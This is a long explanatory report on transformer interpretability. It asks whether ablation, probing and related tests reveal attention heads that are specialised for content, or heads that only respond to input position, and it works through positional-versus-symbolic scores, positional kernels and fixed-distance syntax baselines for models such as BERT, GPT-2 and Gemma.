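# Do ablation and probing reveal specialised transformer components, or effects of input position?

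## What do ablation and probing measure, and where does input position come in?

Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models, and interpretability research tries to explain how they work. Much of this research assigns functions to individual parts, such as handling grammar or looking up a fact from earlier in the text. For evidence, researchers usually either remove the part and find that the ability suffers (ablation), or train a small classifier on the part's internal activity and find that it can recover the relevant information (probing).

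Ablation and probing can both make a component look specialised when it is only responding to input position. If the subject is the second word of every test sentence, a component that always fetches the second word will appear to find subjects. How often this has happened, and to which claims, is an empirical question.

### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which is its entry in a learned table, and each layer of the model then adds to it. A layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The attention block consists of several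 attention heads, which move information between tokens, while the feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Because each part adds its output to the vector, the final prediction is, apart from normalisation, a sum of contributions from all the parts. A natural way to study a part is therefore to remove it and see how the prediction changes. In this report, "component" means any part that can be studied this way, whether a head, a feed-forward block or a whole layer.

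A head first decides how much weight each token gets. From the vector at token i it computes a query qᵢ, and from the vector at each token j a key kⱼ. The score is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query, and the head turns scores into weights that sum to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The head then multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum and adds the result to the residual stream at token i. A head "attends to" a token when that token's weight is large. The weights must sum to one, and many heads put most of the weight on the first token regardless of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink.

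In models that generate text, a causal mask limits the attention sum for token i to tokens up to and including i, so the vector at the third token does not depend on the fourth.

### How position enters

The score formula does not depend on the positions of tokens i and j, so designers have to add order through a mask or some other marker. Li (2026) shows in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that without one, shuffling the input only shuffles the output in the same way, so each word would get the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

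The simplest way to encode position is a second learned table with one vector per position. The model adds the vector for each token's position to that token's embedding. GPT-2 and BERT, two older models used in much interpretability work, do this. Position is therefore mixed with content in the residual stream before the first layer runs.

Most newer models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, use rotary encoding, which *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) describes as the current default. It leaves the embeddings unchanged and rotates the queries and keys. A query at position m rotates by an angle mθ and a key at position n by nθ, so their dot product depends on position only through the difference (n − m)θ. Different pairs of dimensions use different values of θ. The encoding treats tokens 10 and 13 the same way as tokens 50 and 53. In principle, a rotary model therefore has access to the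 distances between tokens but not to their absolute positions.

In practice it has both, because the mask supplies the rest. If a head scores all tokens equally, each available token gets a weight of 1/2 at token 2 and 1/10 at token 10, so the size of the weight reveals the position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured such traces in three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Over the first five tokens, they attributed 49% of the trace to the mask in Mistral, 62% in Llama and 80% in Qwen, and the remainder to the residual stream, though they call this split approximate. The traces were small after about the first 25 tokens, but short test sentences fit entirely within that range.

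The causal mask alone can give a model information about position. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with no position encoding, found them competitive with ordinary ones, and used probes to read absolute position from their activations. They conjectured that each token in effect counts its predecessors. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) casts some doubt on this explanation. It reports that masked models without encodings could learn a bias towards the start of a sequence but not one towards the end, which looks more like a built-in bias towards early tokens than counting. The issue also applies to current models, since Kimi K3 has no position encoding in its global-attention layers, according to *ConvPE* (2026). With or without position encodings, a component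 that seems to respond to meaning could be responding to position.

### Ablation, patching and probing

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative, and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers may set the output to zero or to its average over many texts, and the choice can affect the result. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe removing a head, measuring the change in performance and inferring whether the head was necessary. A fall in performance shows that removing the head matters on those inputs, but not why. For example, a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Ablating a component harms the prediction if the component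 handled any of this information. A result with no fall in performance is also ambiguous, because another head may compensate for the missing one.

Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark it is. The language and type of sentence can't explain the shift, because they were the same in both runs. A patch thus traces what differs between two prompts, which can include position. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the right answer is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the answer "John", which changes both the name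 and its position. A component that carries "the answer is the first name" and one that carries "the answer is John" would both show an effect. If the names are swapped throughout, so that the prompt begins "Mary and John" and Mary gives the milk, the answer still changes from "Mary" to "John" but stays in second place, so the patch traces only the name.

Probing examines a model's activations without changing them. Researchers run the model on labelled inputs, such as sentences with positive or negative sentiment, save the activations at some layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from them. They then test the probe on unseen sentences. High accuracy means that the information can be read from that layer, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it does not mean the model uses that information. A flexible enough probe may also have learned the task by itself,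 so careful studies add control tasks.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a model's refusal of harmful requests to show what each kind of evidence supports. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. A successful intervention supports the claim that changing the activations there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism. Published work often claims more than its evidence supports. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, an appeal for stricter reporting, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five offered a measure such as an ablation effect as causal support without stating those assumptions. The sample was hand-picked and coded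 by one person, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The gap between evidence and claim is still real, because showing that removing a head matters, or that information can be read from it, does not establish that the head finds subjects.

### Specialisation, and what resembles it

A component is specialised for a function if its effect follows that function when position varies independently, and is larger for that function than for comparable ones. At least four causes can produce the same strong result on a single test set, and not all of them count as specialisation by this definition.

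A head with a content function attends to particular tokens wherever they appear in the input. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) call this behaviour symbolic in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, and define it by what happens when the tokens are shuffled. A head is acting symbolically if its attention moves with the tokens, and positionally if its attention stays at the same positions whatever tokens land there. They prove that a head can do both on the same input only if it spreads its attention evenly, and so singles out no token or position.

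A positional head can be as specialised as any other, so a positional effect is not necessarily an artefact. Heimersheim and Nanda sketch a toy circuit (a small set of components that together carry out a task) for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of the previous token, so that the vector at "Peace" also contains "Nobel". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Without the head, the completion fails. The head would copy "ice" to "cream" just as readily, but copying the previous token is a specific function that the model depends on. Urrutia and colleagues also prove that some operations are intrinsically positional, in the sense that no head acting symbolically can carry them out. To test a positional head, the experimenter reverses the design, changing the words and keeping their positions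 fixed.

Removing a component can also hurt subject-finding because the component provides general support, meaning that nearly everything the model does depends on it. Comparisons can test for this. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) studied a model that takes both images and text, and zeroed the heads that seem to determine which of the two it follows. Zeroing them clearly reduced that ability but hardly changed scores on general language and vision tests, and zeroing the same number of random heads did little. These comparisons count against general support as the explanation, but they don't test for effects of input position.

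Test data has a positional confound when content is correlated with position. A head that responds to position can then be mislabelled as one that responds to content, though it may still have a real positional function.

### The subject at token 2

Suppose a researcher has 100 sentences such as "The dog barked" and wants to find the attention head that tracks grammatical subjects. She counts a head as successful on a sentence when it puts most of its attention from the verb on the subject. The subject is token 2 in all 100 sentences. A head that always attends to token 2 therefore scores 100%, and she labels it a subject head.

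She checks this by ablating the head, which means setting its output to zero. Each sentence is followed by the question "Who did it?" Suppose the model relies on this head to answer. The head copies "dog" into the vector at "barked", and later layers carry it from there to the answer. When she ablates the head, the model answers wrongly, but its arithmetic is unharmed. Removing random heads has no effect. She then trains a probe to name the subject from the head's output, and it is almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. Ablation and probing agree, and both results are true, since removing the head did matter and the subject was readable from its output. But she would have got the same results if the head had really followed subjects.

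If "Yesterday" is added at the front, the subject moves to token 3 and the head attends to "the", so its score drops to 0%, while a head that follows subjects still scores 100%. The probe does no better than guessing, because "the" comes before "dog" and the causal mask keeps information about the dog out of the vector for "the". Ablating the head no longer reduces the number of correct answers, because the head was not passing on information about the subject.

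"Yesterday" alone is not enough, though. A head that attends to whatever stands one token before the verb would survive it. To catch that one, the extra word has to go between subject and verb:

| Test sentences | Always attends to token 2 | Attends one token back from the verb | Follows the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog barked" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Yesterday the dog barked" | 0% | 100% | 100% |
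| "The dog suddenly barked" | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" against "friendly lamb". They tested Pythia, a family of open models released for research. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, one head gave the clarifying word an average attention of 0.76, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for that model's heads. But the clarifying word always came immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that simply attended to the previous word could have produced the same result. They then separated the two words with a filler phrase, as in "tense kind of atmosphere", and also changed the clarifying word's part of speech. After these changes, the candidate heads in the smallest model did poorly at attending to the clarifying word, whereas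 several in a model with 410 million parameters kept attending to it.

Ablation would not have revealed the heads' sensitivity to position. Removing the candidate heads impaired disambiguation in both models, and more so in the smaller one, where the heads were more sensitive to position. English adjectives usually come right before their nouns, so a head that copies the preceding word will help with "marinated lamb" even if it has no preference for clarifying words.

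## How can one tell whether an attention head follows position or content?

Adding "Yesterday" or "suddenly" to a sentence can show that a head that seems to track subjects actually follows position, but only if the researcher already has subjects in mind. Urrutia and colleagues based their definitions of positional and symbolic behaviour on shuffling the tokens, and turned those definitions into a more general test that doesn't require a guess about what the head does.

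### Two definitions, and why a head can't usefully meet both

Take a head that is computing its attention from the last token of a text. Let s(k, j) be the score it would give to token k's vector if that vector stood at position j. In the text as written, every token stands at its own position, so the actual scores are s(1, 1), s(2, 2) and so on. The others, such as s(2, 1), are hypothetical, but anyone with the model's weights can calculate them. In this notation the definitions are:

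- The head acts positionally if s(k, j) = s(j, j) for all earlier tokens k and positions j. Putting a different token at position j leaves the score there unchanged.
- The head acts symbolically if s(k, j) = s(k, k) for all k and j. Moving token k elsewhere leaves that token's score unchanged.

Suppose "Alice" is at position 1 with a score of 3 and "Bob" is at position 2 with a score of 1. If the names trade places, a positional head gives Bob 3 and Alice 1, because position 1 still gets 3. A symbolic head still gives Alice 3 and Bob 1.

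A head that met both definitions would have to score Alice and Bob equally. Replacing Alice with Bob at position 1 would not change the score, because the head is positional, so s(2, 1) = s(1, 1). Moving Bob back to position 2 would not change it either, because the head is symbolic, so s(2, 2) = s(2, 1). The same argument applies to any pair of earlier tokens, so all their scores are equal and the head spreads its attention evenly over them. Urrutia and colleagues call this the positional-symbolic exclusion principle.

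Real heads meet the definitions only approximately, so the theorem takes the form of a bound. Let P be the average squared change in score when a position gets a different token, and S the average squared change when a token gets a different position. Both averages run over all pairs, including a token paired with itself. Then

Var(s(1, 1), …, s(n−1, n−1)) ≤ P + S

The proof uses the same two steps as before to get from one actual score to another. The squared difference between the two scores is at most twice the sum of the squared steps. A variance is half the average squared difference between two random draws, so the factors of two cancel. For a positional head with scores of 3 and 1, the variance is 1, P is 0 and S is 2. If P and S are both small, the scores must be close together, and so must the attention weights.

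### From definitions to scores

A long text has too many possible orderings to test them all, so Urrutia and colleagues test only swaps. They divide the prompt into consecutive blocks and record the average attention weight that the last token gives to each block. Then they swap two blocks and measure again at the same two positions, which gives one pair of averages from before the swap and another from after it.

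They compare the pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The positional score compares the new pair with the old one, and the symbolic score compares it with the old one reversed, which is what the pair would become if attention moved with the blocks. They average each score over many swaps, giving more weight to swaps between blocks that had received very different amounts of attention.

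For example, a prompt might contain two blocks, "Alice likes the color red" and "Bob likes the color blue", followed by a question about Alice. Before the blocks are swapped, a head gives the first block an average weight of 0.08 per token and the second 0.02.

| What happens after the swap | New weights (first place, second place) | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention stays in place | 0.08, 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
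| Attention moves with Alice | 0.02, 0.08 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Attention evens out | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The value 0.47 is (0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.08) / (0.08² + 0.02²). Because attention weights are never negative, a head that fails one of the tests completely can still get a substantial score on it. If the head had favoured Alice by only two to one, the lower score would have been 0.80. A high positional score therefore means little without the symbolic score for comparison.

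Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the weights. If a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which is outside all the blocks, its label depends entirely on how it divides the remaining 5%.

### What the test found

The main test used prompts with 256 name-colour pairs, each forming a block, followed by a question about one of them. Urrutia and colleagues chose nine evenly spaced blocks, asked about each in turn and made nine swaps per question. They tested five small instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen2 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion.

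In Gemma, heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, while heads in later layers were more symbolic. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads, which Urrutia and colleagues present as strong support for the exclusion principle. The support is weaker than they suggest, because the scoring method itself produces part of the correlation. In the example above, any pair of weights that turns towards (0.02, 0.08) turns away from (0.08, 0.02).

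All five models use rotary encoding, which rotates each pair of dimensions at its own frequency. A head's score is the sum of contributions from these pairs, so Urrutia and colleagues could also run the test on each frequency separately. Gemma's fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens, and its slowest would need roughly 58,000.

Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. At the fastest frequencies, some heads scored high on both tests, which by the exclusion principle means their attention was nearly even. Slow pairs behave symbolically because they rotate so little. The slowest turns by only about 6° over a thousand tokens, so its contribution depends on content and barely changes with the token's position. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on visual generation models, describes the same division, with slow pairs matching content and fast pairs selecting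 nearby positions.

Still, frequency does not reliably show whether a whole head follows position or content. Gemma's head 12:0 (the first head in layer 12) acts symbolically at one frequency, positionally at another and evenly at a third. According to *AdaRoPE* (2026), which studied a simplified retrieval problem, the useful frequencies also depend on how far back a head has to search. Some heads need only the preceding token, while others cover the whole text.

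### Restricting a model to one frequency

The results from Gemma are correlations. To find out whether frequency limits what a head can do, Urrutia and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch, each with one layer, one head and a single rotary frequency. Each input had 32 context tokens and a final query token. The ten frequencies ranged from no rotation to one full turn over the whole input.

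In the positional task, the query was a number, and the model had to return the symbol at that position. In the symbolic task, the query was a symbol, and the model had to find its earlier occurrence and return the number attached to it. A head that acts symbolically cannot solve the positional task in a one-layer model, because shuffling the context changes the right answer but not the model's output. A positional head fails at the symbolic task for the converse reason, though this proof assumes that no feed-forward network processes the head's output.

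As the theory predicted, trained models with slow frequencies did badly on the positional task, and those with faster ones did badly on the symbolic task. In the solution that Urrutia and colleagues constructed for the positional task, a query for position j gives position i a score of cos(θ(j − i)), where θ is the rotation per token. If the rotation adds up to half a turn over the input, the right position scores about 0.0045 higher than its neighbours. At a hundredth of that speed, the margin is about 0.00000045, too small to single out one token. If rotation is too fast, the cosine returns to its peak within the text, and another position can score about as high as the right one.

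In a third task, the queried symbol occurred twice and the model had to use the later occurrence, so both content and position mattered. A model with one frequency could not solve this task, but a model with two could if one frequency was zero and the other was not too fast. At least in these tiny models, the available frequencies determine which kinds of task a head can learn.

An unsuitable frequency reduced accuracy more at some positions than at others. On the positional task, models with frequencies that were too slow did worst when the answer was in the middle of the prompt, whereas on the symbolic task, models with frequencies that were too fast did best there. Accuracy can thus depend strongly on position even when a model relies on matching content.

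A larger follow-up suggests that the positional and symbolic scores reflect how a model works. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on two puzzles. In one, each number gave the distance to the next token to visit, and in the other, letters identified it. By the time accuracy peaked, the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number puzzle required both kinds of head, while the letter puzzle required only symbolic ones.

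They then lengthened the inputs with tokens the models could ignore. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, about 50 times its training length, while the number model barely worked on longer inputs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar gap on simplified versions of the tasks, without step-by-step reasoning. With 100 tokens, all three were below 10% on numbers and above 65% on letters. The length tests did not use the head scores, so these results are independent evidence that the distinction matters, although nobody scored the heads of the three commercial models.

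### Positional kernels

The swap test gives each head two numbers. A positional kernel instead shows how a head would distribute its attention if only position counted. The idea fits most naturally with models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector to each token's embedding. If the key at position j is the sum of a positional part Pⱼ and a content part Eⱼ, then for a query q

exp(q·(Pⱼ + Eⱼ) / √d) = exp(q·Pⱼ / √d) × exp(q·Eⱼ / √d)

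Rescaling the positional factors to sum to 1 gives the kernel. Multiplying each kernel weight by its content factor and rescaling again gives the head's actual attention. In the first layer, the kernel is the attention the head would have if every token were the same word. For later layers, one can estimate Pⱼ by averaging the keys at position j over several hundred texts, so that differences in content roughly cancel.

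In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, most kernels have one of three shapes: a sharp peak on the last few tokens, a slow decline with distance, or a nearly even spread. Kernels can distinguish heads that share a label. Researchers had described heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 (layer first, then head) as duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. The kernels of 0.1 and 0.10 favour nearby tokens, while that of 0.5 is close to even. Head 0.1 therefore follows both content and position, preferring duplicates, especially nearby ones.

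The method is less reliable in later layers. It assumes that each position contributes a fixed vector, but later layers may also encode information that doesn't correspond to fixed positions, such as which sentence a token belongs to.

### A census of fixed patterns

In *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) averaged each head's attention matrix over a few texts to find heads whose average attention depends only on the distance between positions. If only distance matters, shifting every position by one step leaves the averaged matrix R unchanged, treating the end of the text as joined to the beginning. This means that R commutes with the shift π (πR = Rπ).

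Thornton measured the size of πR − Rπ, averaged it over shifts and divided the average by the value for a random matrix. He classes a head as positional if the result is below 0.5 and as a content head if it is above 0.9. Voita and colleagues use a simpler rule, calling a head positional if its largest weight falls at one fixed distance at least 90% of the time.

By Thornton's measure, GPT-2 Small has 7 positional, 13 mixed and 124 content heads, and Gemma 2 has 10 positional heads out of 208. Thornton defines positional heads more narrowly than the swap test does, so these small numbers are compatible with the swap test's finding of positional behaviour across Gemma's early layers. For example, the head from the previous section that always attends to token 2 is purely positional in the swap test. Thornton's measure would not class it as positional, because the distance between token 2 and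 the current token keeps changing, so his "content" class can include heads that ignore content.

Thornton took the seven heads in GPT-2 Small whose attention least resembled a distance pattern and replaced each head's attention with its own average, which is the same for every text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by 0.2%. Giving the same heads a uniform pattern instead raised perplexity by 89%. So on these texts, the seven heads' attention had to be uneven, but it hardly had to respond to the words.

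Averaging can also make a head that follows content look positional. Two of the seven positional heads in GPT-2 Small are 0.1 and 0.5, the duplicate-token heads. Duplicates occur at different distances in different texts, so averaging over texts can obscure the heads' preference for them and produce a pattern close to the kernel. Replacing these heads with a fixed pattern raises average perplexity only slightly, but this doesn't show that they follow position, because the average could hide a large increase on the few sentences that depend on finding a duplicate.

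### Ablation damage does not reveal a head's type

Thornton also set each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads to zero in turn. On average, perplexity rose by almost the same amount for positional heads (2.75%) and content heads (2.89%). None of the 20 most positional heads was among the 20 whose removal did the least damage.

He calls the two rankings orthogonal, or unrelated, but his figures suggest a moderate relationship. Two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would share about three of their top 20 on average, and none only about 4% of the time. The rank correlation between Thornton's measure and ablation damage was −0.40, so removing heads closer to a fixed distance pattern tended to do *more* damage. The class averages probably look alike because two content heads in the first layer have very large effects.

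Neither result would let a researcher infer a head's type from the damage caused by removing it. Removal takes away the head's attention pattern and everything it copies, whether position or content determined the pattern. To test whether a head needs to respond to content, one can keep the head and fix only its attention pattern. Thornton gave the six most positional heads in GPT-2 Small fixed patterns based on distance, and perplexity rose by only 0.3%. Doing the same to Gemma's ten positional heads left perplexity essentially unchanged, but doing it to the model's ten most extreme content heads raised perplexity by 12.8%.

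Fixing a head's attention pattern can show whether the head follows position or subjects only if subjects appear in different positions in the test data. If the subject is always token 2, a head that follows subjects will do just as well when its attention is locked to token 2.

### The label belongs to a head on an input

The definitions of Urrutia and colleagues apply to a head on a particular input. In their results, most of Gemma's heads behaved symbolically when the question was about the first name-colour pair, but the balance gradually reversed in favour of positional behaviour as the question moved towards the 256th pair. A single prompt could therefore have supported either description of the same model. In the extreme case where all the earlier key vectors are identical, any rotary head acts positionally, because the keys differ only in position.

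The definitions can miss position information in the vectors themselves. In a model without position encoding, every head is symbolic by definition, since its score formula contains no positions. But Haviv and colleagues could read absolute position from the activations of such models. A head could attend to whichever vector encodes position 2 and still count as symbolic, because the definition involves moving the vector along with its position information. Swapping blocks of text and rerunning the model avoids this problem, since the vector for whatever text is now at position 2 will encode that position.

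### Where a head reads and what it writes

All three methods show only where a head gets its information, not what it passes on. A previous-token head attends by position, but a probe on its output could identify the copied word and make the head look as if it follows content.

Attention weights can also exaggerate a head's contribution. If the vector that a head copies from a token is close to zero, even a large weight on that token has little effect. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector that the head would write from that position. The swap test could also use these adjusted weights, which measure how much a head writes but not what effect that information has.

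Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure each head's effect on the answer, using questions that a model can't answer by matching words. In their illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki", a character in the text. One has an attention weight of 0.30 but doesn't raise the score of "Yuki". The other has a weight of only 0.08 but raises that score substantially, so ranking the heads by attention would pick the wrong one.

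Their method multiplies each attention weight by how much the vector the head writes raises the correct answer's score, then compares the results for the relevant passage with those for the rest of the text. They placed the passage at ten different depths, so a head tied to one position was unlikely to rank high. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads cut a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000. When they ranked heads in the same way but by attention alone, ablating the top 50 reduced the measure to 0.148.

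Gema and colleagues also ablated heads that raised the answer's score mainly from other parts of the text. This did no more harm than removing random heads, so the result is not explained simply by removing heads chosen for raising the answer's score. The method that includes what heads write had a clear advantage over attention alone in three of the six models tested and roughly none in two. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only ranking found the more damaging heads, with a score of 0.118 after 20 ablations against 0.369 for the other method.

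## Do heads said to track grammar do better than a fixed-distance rule?

Gema and colleagues could place the same passage at ten depths because moving it left the right answer unchanged. The swap test is harder to apply to grammar because English uses word order to show who did what to whom, so moving a word often changes its role or breaks the sentence. Instead, researchers usually leave the sentences as they are and work out how well a head could do by distance alone.

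### The fixed-distance baseline

Linguists describe a sentence as a set of dependencies, each linking a word to the word it depends on. In "She ate the apple", "apple" depends on "ate" as its object, and "the" depends on "apple" as its determiner. The technical name for the word depended on is "head", but "parent" avoids confusion with attention heads. Many of these links have a typical length. For instance, an English adjective usually comes right before its noun.

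To score an attention head on objects, a researcher goes through annotated text and counts how often the head's largest weight runs from an object to its verb. For the baseline, she ignores the attention head and counts distances:

| Distance back to the verb | Example | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | "ate apples" | 25 |
| 2 words | "ate the apple" | 40 |
| 3 words | "ate the red apple" | 20 |
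| 4 or more words | "ate the last red apple" | 15 |

Always picking the word two places before the object finds the verb 40 times out of 100. No other distance does better, so the baseline is 40%. In general, if Nₖ of the N pairs in a text are k words apart, the baseline is the largest value of Nₖ / N. A head that always attends at one distance cannot beat this baseline on that text.

These counts are invented, but *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports a 40% baseline for objects in Wall Street Journal text. The baseline for noun compounds such as "stock market" was 70.2%. A head with 70% accuracy would therefore be well above the baseline for objects but no better than the baseline for compounds.

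### Grammar heads in translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, built this baseline into their definition of a grammar head. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, and studied the 48 heads of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. It has no causal mask, so its heads can attend in both directions. They gave the important heads three labels:

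- A positional head favours one relative position, by the 90% rule already mentioned. In practice this was always the word just before or just after.
- A syntactic head finds subjects, objects, adjectives or adverbs with an accuracy at least 10% above the fixed-distance baseline.
- A rare-word head points to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. This label had no threshold, but in a model trained on film subtitles one such head picked the rarest token in 66% of sentences, leaving out those made up only of very common words.

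The English-to-Russian tests used one model trained on subtitles and another trained on a standard translation dataset, and scored each relation in both directions. The best heads beat the baseline by 15 to 38 percentage points for objects and 10 to 32 for subjects, but only by 1 to 10 for adjectives and 2 to 9 for adverbs. It is unclear whether the "10%" in the definition means percentage points. If it does, none of these adverb heads qualifies, but if it means a relative difference, a score of 42% against a baseline of 33% easily qualifies.

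The best verb-to-subject head was 45% accurate in one model and 77% accurate in the subtitle model. Voita and colleagues suspect the difference arises because subtitles contain many more first- and second-person subjects, which make the relation more important for translation. But subtitle sentences are also about a third as long, so there are fewer wrong words a head could attend to.

To test which heads the models needed, they then multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate, which gradually shut off the unneeded heads. The model trained on the standard dataset kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The subtitle model kept 4 heads and lost 0.25 points. Heads with clear positional or syntactic roles were shut off last.

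The pruning results do not favour grammar over position, because both kinds of head survived. The surviving heads could also change during the extra training, and when few remained, some positional heads began to track dependencies as well. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) replaced all but one head in each encoder layer with fixed positional patterns before training, and translation quality did not suffer. With little training data, it improved by up to 3 BLEU points. These results are compatible with grammar heads being useful, but only about one per layer.

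### How far BERT's heads exceed the baseline

Clark and colleagues examined the 144 heads of BERT-base, and Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, the 384 heads of BERT-large. Both took the best head for each relation and compared it with the best fixed distance. The table gives the head's accuracy, the baseline and the difference between them:

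| Relation | Example | BERT-base (Clark and colleagues) | BERT-large (Htut and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "**ate** the **apple**" | 86.8 / 40.0 (+46.8) | 86.4 / 40.5 (+45.9) |
| Determiner | "**the** red **apple**" | 94.3 / 51.7 (+42.6) | 96.3 / 56.7 (+39.6) |
| Passive auxiliary | "**was** quickly **sold**" | 82.5 / 40.5 (+42.0) | – |
| Noun after a preposition | "**on** the **chair**" | 76.3 / 34.6 (+41.7) | 88.8 / 38.7 (+50.1) |
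| Clause as object | "**said** she **left**" | 48.8 / 12.4 (+36.4) | – |
| Clause marker | "**that** she **left**" | 50.7 / 14.5 (+36.2) | 72.1 / 53.7 (+18.4) |
| Possessive | "**her** red **apple**" | 80.5 / 47.7 (+32.8) | – |
| Subject | "the **dog** **barked**" | 58.5 / 45.5 (+13.0) | 60.7 / 40.4 (+20.3) |
| Auxiliary | "**has** **eaten**" | 81.1 / 71.5 (+9.6) | 81.0 / 55.5 (+25.5) |
| Adverb | "**quickly** **left**" | 48.8 / 40.2 (+8.6) | 62.6 / 57.6 (+5.0) |
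| Verb particle | "**gave** **up**" | 99.1 / 91.4 (+7.7) | – |
| Adjective | "**red** **apple**" | 75.6 / 68.3 (+7.3) | 84.0 / 78.7 (+5.3) |
| Preposition after its parent | "**sat** **on** the chair" | 66.7 / 61.8 (+4.9) | – |
| Noun compound | "**stock** **market**" | 70.4 / 70.2 (+0.2) | – |

Htut and colleagues tested seven further relations and found margins from 8 points for nouns such as "chair" in "sat on the chair" to 31 points for nouns that modify other nouns. In RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, they found that the margins for adjectives and adverbs shrank to less than one point. Choosing the best of 384 heads does not by itself produce scores like these. In a BERT-large with random weights, the best heads reached only 11% to 22%, below the fixed-distance baseline for 14 of the 15 relations. The exception was adverbial clauses, where the baseline was only 10%.

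High accuracy can be almost no evidence that a head tracks grammar, as with noun compounds, but a small margin over the fixed-distance rule is not always trivial. For verb particles, the rule is already 91.4% accurate, so no head could beat it by more than 8.6 points, but the best head made only about a tenth as many errors.

Head 4-10 in BERT-base was the best head for compounds, adjectives, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. A rule that always picks the next word does equally well on compounds, but the head beats that rule by 42 points on passive auxiliaries. Its compound score is therefore no evidence that it tracks compounds, but its passive auxiliary score shows that it does more than attend to the next word.

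### What a fixed distance leaves out

A head can outperform every fixed-distance rule without tracking grammar. For example, a head that attends from each word to the nearest verb on its left would link "apple" to "ate" however many adjectives stand between them, and would score far above 40% on objects. But in "ate the apple yesterday", it would also link "yesterday" to "ate", although "yesterday" is not an object. Such a head selects words by class and nearness, much as head 0.1 in GPT-2 Small prefers nearby duplicates.

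Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads with simple rules on coreference, the task of finding which earlier phrase a word such as "she" refers to. Picking the nearest earlier mention was right 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. BERT's best head reached 65%, but a hand-written rule that also checked number, gender and person reached 69%. Neither BERT study compared single heads with a nearest-word rule on subjects and objects.

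*What Does BERT Look At?* also reports a stricter comparison for all 144 heads together. A classifier given their attention and information about the words found the correct grammatical parent for 77% of words, substantially more than a classifier given the words and the distances between them. BERT's attention as a whole therefore carries grammatical information beyond word identity and distance, though the result doesn't identify the heads responsible.

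Individual heads often seem to track both grammar and position. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) reports that, across four tasks, an average of 71% of BERT's syntactic heads also counted as local heads, which attend to nearby tokens. Subject heads overlapped strongly with heads that attend to the next word, and object heads with heads that attend to the previous word, as expected from English word order.

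### Testing heads on broken sentences and wrong labels

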